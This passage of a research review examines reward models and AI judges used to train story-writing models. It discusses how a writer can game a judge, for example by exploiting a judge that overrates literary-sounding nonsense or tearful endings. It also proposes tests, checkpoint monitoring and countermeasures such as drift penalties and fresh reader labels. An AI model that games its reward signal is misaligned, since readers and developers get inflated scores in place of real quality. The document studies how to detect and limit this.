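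Two selectors choosing at random would pick the same draft 6% of the time, and each would lose to the other 47% of the time. StoryReward is therefore clearly better than its rivals, but the comparison doesn't measure how much better its picks are than a random draft. Some of those rivals did worse than guessing on StoryRMB, so beating them could be easy. The annotators' rankings could be used to measure the gain over random choice, by comparing the average rank of StoryReward's picks with 8.5, the average for a random pick from 16 drafts.

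#### Training a writer on GenRM's verdicts

Li and colleagues at Alibaba trained a writer by reinforcement learning. They started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had extra training on about 30 billion tokens of story text. They fine-tuned it on roughly 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with a background, outline and character profiles that Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models had generated from the text. They then trained it with rewards from GenRM, which matched screenwriters' preferences on 68.3% of pairs. Annotators compared the final model's stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

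| Compared with | Trained writer preferred | Tie | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is the strongest evidence that training against a story reward model can produce stories people prefer. People made these comparisons, so the win over Gemini isn't circular, even though GenRM was trained partly on Gemini's analyses.

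Li and colleagues also trained a writer with the same procedure but the scalar reward model, which was only 54.1% accurate on the screenwriters' pairs. Annotators preferred the GenRM-trained writer's stories to this writer's 62.7% of the time. Based on the results in the table, the scalar-trained writer would beat the untrained one only about 56% of the time, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and ties are left out. This suggests that a weak reward contributes little.

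The experiment is a limited test of gaming for two reasons. The writer had to follow an outline, so it had little freedom to raise its score with an arbitrary ending. The annotators also judged only the finished writer, not versions from different stages of training, so their ratings don't show whether more training would have improved the stories further or started to spoil them. Li and colleagues cite the smoothly rising reward as a sign of stable training, but the reward would also rise smoothly if the writer were steadily learning to exploit GenRM.

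#### Planning for endings that are hard to predict

Sui and colleagues changed the writing model's instructions without changing its weights. Claude Sonnet first extracts seven scenes, or "beats", from a *New Yorker* story or a well-known classic, noting the action, the technique and what makes each memorable. The writing model then adapts these beats to a new idea in a detailed plan that lists what each scene reveals and withholds, and writes the story from that plan. They applied this pipeline to the 32 EQ-Bench prompts.

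| Writer | Mean no-rate, without and with the pipeline | Late no-rate, without and with the pipeline | EQ-Bench score, without and with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 and 0.749 | 0.137 and 0.340 | 82.0 and 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 and 0.697 | 0.185 and 0.296 | 82.9 and 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 and 0.740 | 0.329 and 0.443 | 83.8 and 81.2 |

All the changes in no-rate are statistically significant except the one in GPT-5.2's mean, but none of the changes in EQ-Bench score are significant. For Claude Sonnet, the pipeline closes 90% of the gap to *The New Yorker* in mean no-rate but only 43% in the last fifth of the story. The pipeline seems better at hiding the ending early in the story than at keeping it open until late.

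Models supplied every score in this comparison. Qwen's forecasts are wrong more often on the pipeline's stories, which could mean that the stories withhold information skilfully or that their events follow less naturally. Fitting the beats of one story to the premise of another might produce either result. Sui and colleagues plan to test whether the gain comes from the plan's detail or the novelty of the combination. The EQ-Bench scores stayed stable, which suggests no general loss of quality, but they don't show whether the endings make sense in hindsight. Human readers could compare each pair of stories for tension and for how well the ending fits.

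#### Rewarding plans that help predict a real chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoided a judge altogether. Their method, Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI), trains a model to plan the next chapter of a published book. The planner receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the story so far, profiles of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter the author really wrote:

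improvement = [1 − PPL(y | x, a)/PPL(y | x)] × 100

Here x is the story information, a is the plan, y is the author's chapter and PPL is perplexity. If the plan lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.67%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. Because the improvement applies to every token, a 2% drop in perplexity over a chapter of 2,000 tokens makes the chapter about e⁴⁰ times as probable.

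Gurung and Lapata used 30 books from 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of them. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen planner's plans made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average. After training, its plans lowered perplexity on the test books by amounts ranging from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction.

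For the human evaluation, the frozen model wrote chapters from the plans, and people with creative-writing jobs compared these chapters with ones by other versions of the system. Each comparison between versions used 20 pairs of chapters from four test books, and one person judged each pair.

| Compared with | Overall preference for chapters from trained plans |
|---|---|
| Chapters written without a plan | 76.5% |
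| Chapters from an untrained planner's plans | 64.7% |
| Chapters by a model fine-tuned directly on the books | 90.0% |

The samples are small. The first two figures fit 13 and 11 wins out of 17, excluding ties. Thirteen wins would just reach statistical significance (p = 0.049), but guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about a third of the time. The evidence that training improved the plans is therefore weaker than the evidence that a trained plan beats no plan. The fine-tuned model was an easy opponent because it often repeated itself.

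Rating each quality separately, readers clearly preferred chapters from trained plans over those written without a plan for creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%), but not for plot (52.9%) or characters (46.7%), where a plan would seem most likely to help. Across 60 comparisons, the perplexity improvement correlated moderately with readers' preferences (Spearman's ρ = 0.33, p = 0.01).

It is hard to game VR-CLI the way one can game a judge, because the score depends on the author's chapter. Adding a weeping burglar to the plan raises the score only if it makes the author's words more predictable. But the planner could still raise its score by listing likely names and phrases, which help with prediction but do little for the writing. The method also can't score a new story, which has no author's chapter to predict. And because the synopsis already outlines the next events, the planner learns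 to develop a twist more than to invent one. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the original chapters to the model's.

### Judges that reward literary-sounding nonsense

A writer can game a judge only by exploiting the judge's errors. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for such errors in OpenAI's models. According to an AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with a plain passage about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly strange versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

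The most extreme versions contained phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher than the plain text, even when they reasoned before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of it. Heilig's latest results had not yet been peer-reviewed, and AFP reported no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

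After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT called some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. Whether or not he is right, a published test phrase can stop working while the fault remains, so a developer should write new nonsense for each test.

Earlier work had similar results. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) asked models to rate the profoundness of sentences such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity" on a five-point scale designed for people.

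Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who had no part in Heilig's research, told AFP that the effect could short-circuit a model's judgement, but that he wasn't sure people are so different, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. If readers also rate the nonsense highly, the judge is reproducing their taste. Only a gap between the judge's and readers' ratings of the same passages shows that a writer could raise its score without pleasing readers.

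The wording of the question may also matter. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), two models, Llama and Phi, rated odd sentences as making less sense than people did. Llama's most common answer was the lowest possible score. People may have been more generous because they also saw some of the sentences in a context, which could have prompted them to imagine one for the rest. The contrast with Heilig's results suggests that a model might recognise nonsense when asked about sense and still reward it when asked about literary quality, although Heilig tested different models. A developer could try asking the judge separately whether the text makes sense.

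#### An error in the judge and an effect of training

Heilig warns that such errors could spread, because companies use models to judge other models' work during development. His ratings show that the error exists in the judges, but not that any company's training taught a writer to exploit it. GPT-5 writes puzzling images, such as the "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" that Saakyan and colleagues' experts rejected, but it could have learned them from published fiction, from people's ratings or from a judge.

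A developer needs an experiment to find out whether the judge is causing a writer to produce nonsense. They would train two copies of the writer for the same number of steps, one against the suspect judge and the other against a different reward. The judge would be the likely cause if nonsense became more common only in the first copy's stories and adding nonsense to old stories raised the judge's scores.

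People have also trained a model directly on a language model's judgements of what is funny. Gwern Branwen's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists a 2025 post by agg, "Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)". As the title indicates, GPT-4.1 judges which joke is funniest, so a rising score would not by itself be evidence that people laugh more.

### Testing a judge with altered stories

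Before using a judge for training, a developer can alter stories in ways that should have a known effect and check whether the scores change accordingly.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a prepared ending for an arbitrary one | Quality falls. Surprise may rise, and suspense before the ending stays the same | The quality score stays level or rises |
| Reveal the outcome in the opening lines | Surprise at the ending falls, and so does the no-rate | The surprise score hardly changes |
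| Shuffle the scenes | Quality and suspense fall | The scores hardly change |
| Add literary-sounding nonsense | Quality falls | The quality score rises |
| Compare only stories of matched length | The judge still agrees with readers about as often | Its accuracy drops towards chance |

The right answer depends on what the score is meant to measure. In the mystery of the will, the burglar is more surprising than the niece, so a measure of pure surprise should score him higher, but a measure of story quality shouldn't. A spoiler is also a poor test of felt suspense, because telling readers about a danger can create suspense, as with the sniper outside Charles's house. Spoilers work better for testing surprise and measures based on unpredictable endings.

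Readers should judge at least a sample of the altered stories, because otherwise the developer is testing the automatic judge against a guess about how people would react. Some stories still work when their scenes are reordered, and a few sentences of strange imagery might improve a dull opening. Matlin and colleagues had no reader judgments of their damaged texts.

The number of stories matters too. If swapping the ending made no difference to a judge, its score would fall for about half the stories by chance. With 50 stories, it would have to fall for at least 33 to be convincing evidence that the judge penalises arbitrary endings. The developer should also compare the average drop with the usual spread of scores among drafts for the same prompt. If drafts typically differ by a full point, a judge that takes off 0.1 points for the burglar will often still give the draft with him the higher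 score.

Matching for length takes more than comparing averages. A developer can sort test pairs into groups with similar differences in length, as Fein and colleagues did for LitBench, or pad one copy of a story with harmless description and see whether its score rises. If it does, training against that score will probably produce longer stories.

### Comparing judges and readers as training proceeds

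Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to train against, because a writer may exploit an error that the tests don't cover, so the developer also needs to monitor the writer. One way is to save a copy of the writer at regular intervals during training and have each copy write stories for the same prompts, none of them from the training data. The training judge scores these stories. A second judge and new readers compare them with stories by the original writer, without being told which writer produced which.

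The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern that signals gaming.

| Training steps | Training judge's average score (of 10) | Second judge prefers the trained writer | Readers prefer the trained writer | Stories that end in tears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 200 | 6.9 | 61% | 60% | 15% |
| 400 | 7.6 | 66% | 64% | 24% |
| 600 | 8.2 | 67% | 57% | 46% |
| 800 | 8.7 | 68% | 46% | 78% |

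Up to step 400, the judges' scores and readers' preference for the trained writer's stories both rise. After that, the training judge's score keeps rising while readers' preference falls, until readers like the trained writer's stories slightly less than the original writer's. The developer should go back to the copy of the writer saved at step 400.

The second judge would have given little warning. Its preference levels off but never falls, because in this example it also overrates tears. A second judge is more useful if it comes from a different model family or works differently, such as a forecasting measure alongside a prompted judge. It takes little enough compute to run at every step, but agreement between two models doesn't rule out a shared error.

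Reader preference percentages are uncertain, so one lower figure isn't enough to show gaming. With 300 comparisons at each stage, the drop from 64% to 57% could be chance, but the drop from 64% to 46% almost certainly isn't. If the training judge's score fell along with readers' preference, unstable training would be a more likely explanation than gaming.

The last column helps to identify the error being exploited. The developer can add tears to some of the original writer's stories and remove them from some of the trained writer's. If the training judge's scores rise when tears are added and fall when they are removed, but readers' preferences don't, the developer has found at least one of the judge's faults. Someone also has to read the stories, because the developer can't count tears until someone has noticed them.

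### What the countermeasures can and can't prevent

#### Limits on drift

The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the writer moves away from the original:

adjusted reward = judge's score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the writer closer to its starting point. This helps prevent broken grammar, endless repetition and other text that the original writer would almost never produce, but it does little to prevent faults that the original writer already had.

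For example, if the original writer uses the burglar in one story in 100, a writer that used him every time and changed nothing else would have a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, from the original. In a story of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token. By comparison, best-of-n sampling produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning limited to a divergence of 1.84 could still put the burglar in about 55% of stories.

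A limit on drift also restricts good changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't produce better text for the same amount of drift. As a related safeguard, Li and colleagues kept training their writer on excerpts from novels during reinforcement learning. This should pull its prose towards published fiction, though it can't correct for GenRM overrating a feature that the novels also have.

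#### Mixed rewards

A developer can combine several scores, so that raising one at the expense of the others no longer improves the total. This works only if the scores make different errors. Pairing the no-rate with a quality score, as Sui and colleagues recommend, could still favour the burglar's ending. It gets both a higher no-rate than the niece's (0.99 compared with 0.80) and a higher mark from the invented judge (8.1 compared with 6.8), so any weighted average of the two would choose it.

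If the scores are averaged, a large gain in suspense can make up for a small loss of coherence in every story. Requiring a minimum for each score prevents this, although the writer can still push each score just past its minimum. For surprise, the most useful addition would be a measure of post-dictability that agrees with readers' judgements, since it would directly distinguish the niece from the burglar.

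#### New labels from readers

The most direct remedy is to collect readers' judgements on the writer's latest stories, retrain the judge on them and continue training the writer. Faults that were too rare to matter in the first set of labels become common in later ones. In the invented training run, stories that end in tears go from 12% of the writer's output to 78%, which gives readers many chances to show that they dislike them. Some pairs should include an older story, because the judge can't learn whether readers dislike tearful endings from a choice between two of them.

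New labels arrive only after the writer has exploited an error in the judge for a while, and the retrained judge will have errors of its own. Labels are also most expensive for surprise, where they are most needed, because readers agree so little about it that each pair of endings needs many readers to produce a reliable label.

New labels also cannot stop a writer from moving towards what readers like, even if a critic would call the result worse. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by human authors and by ChatGPT writing in the same style. Almost all of them rated ChatGPT's stories higher overall, possibly because these were clearer and less complex. A judge retrained on such ratings would push a writer to explain more and leave less open, but this would not be gaming, because the judge would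 be faithfully reflecting those readers' preferences.
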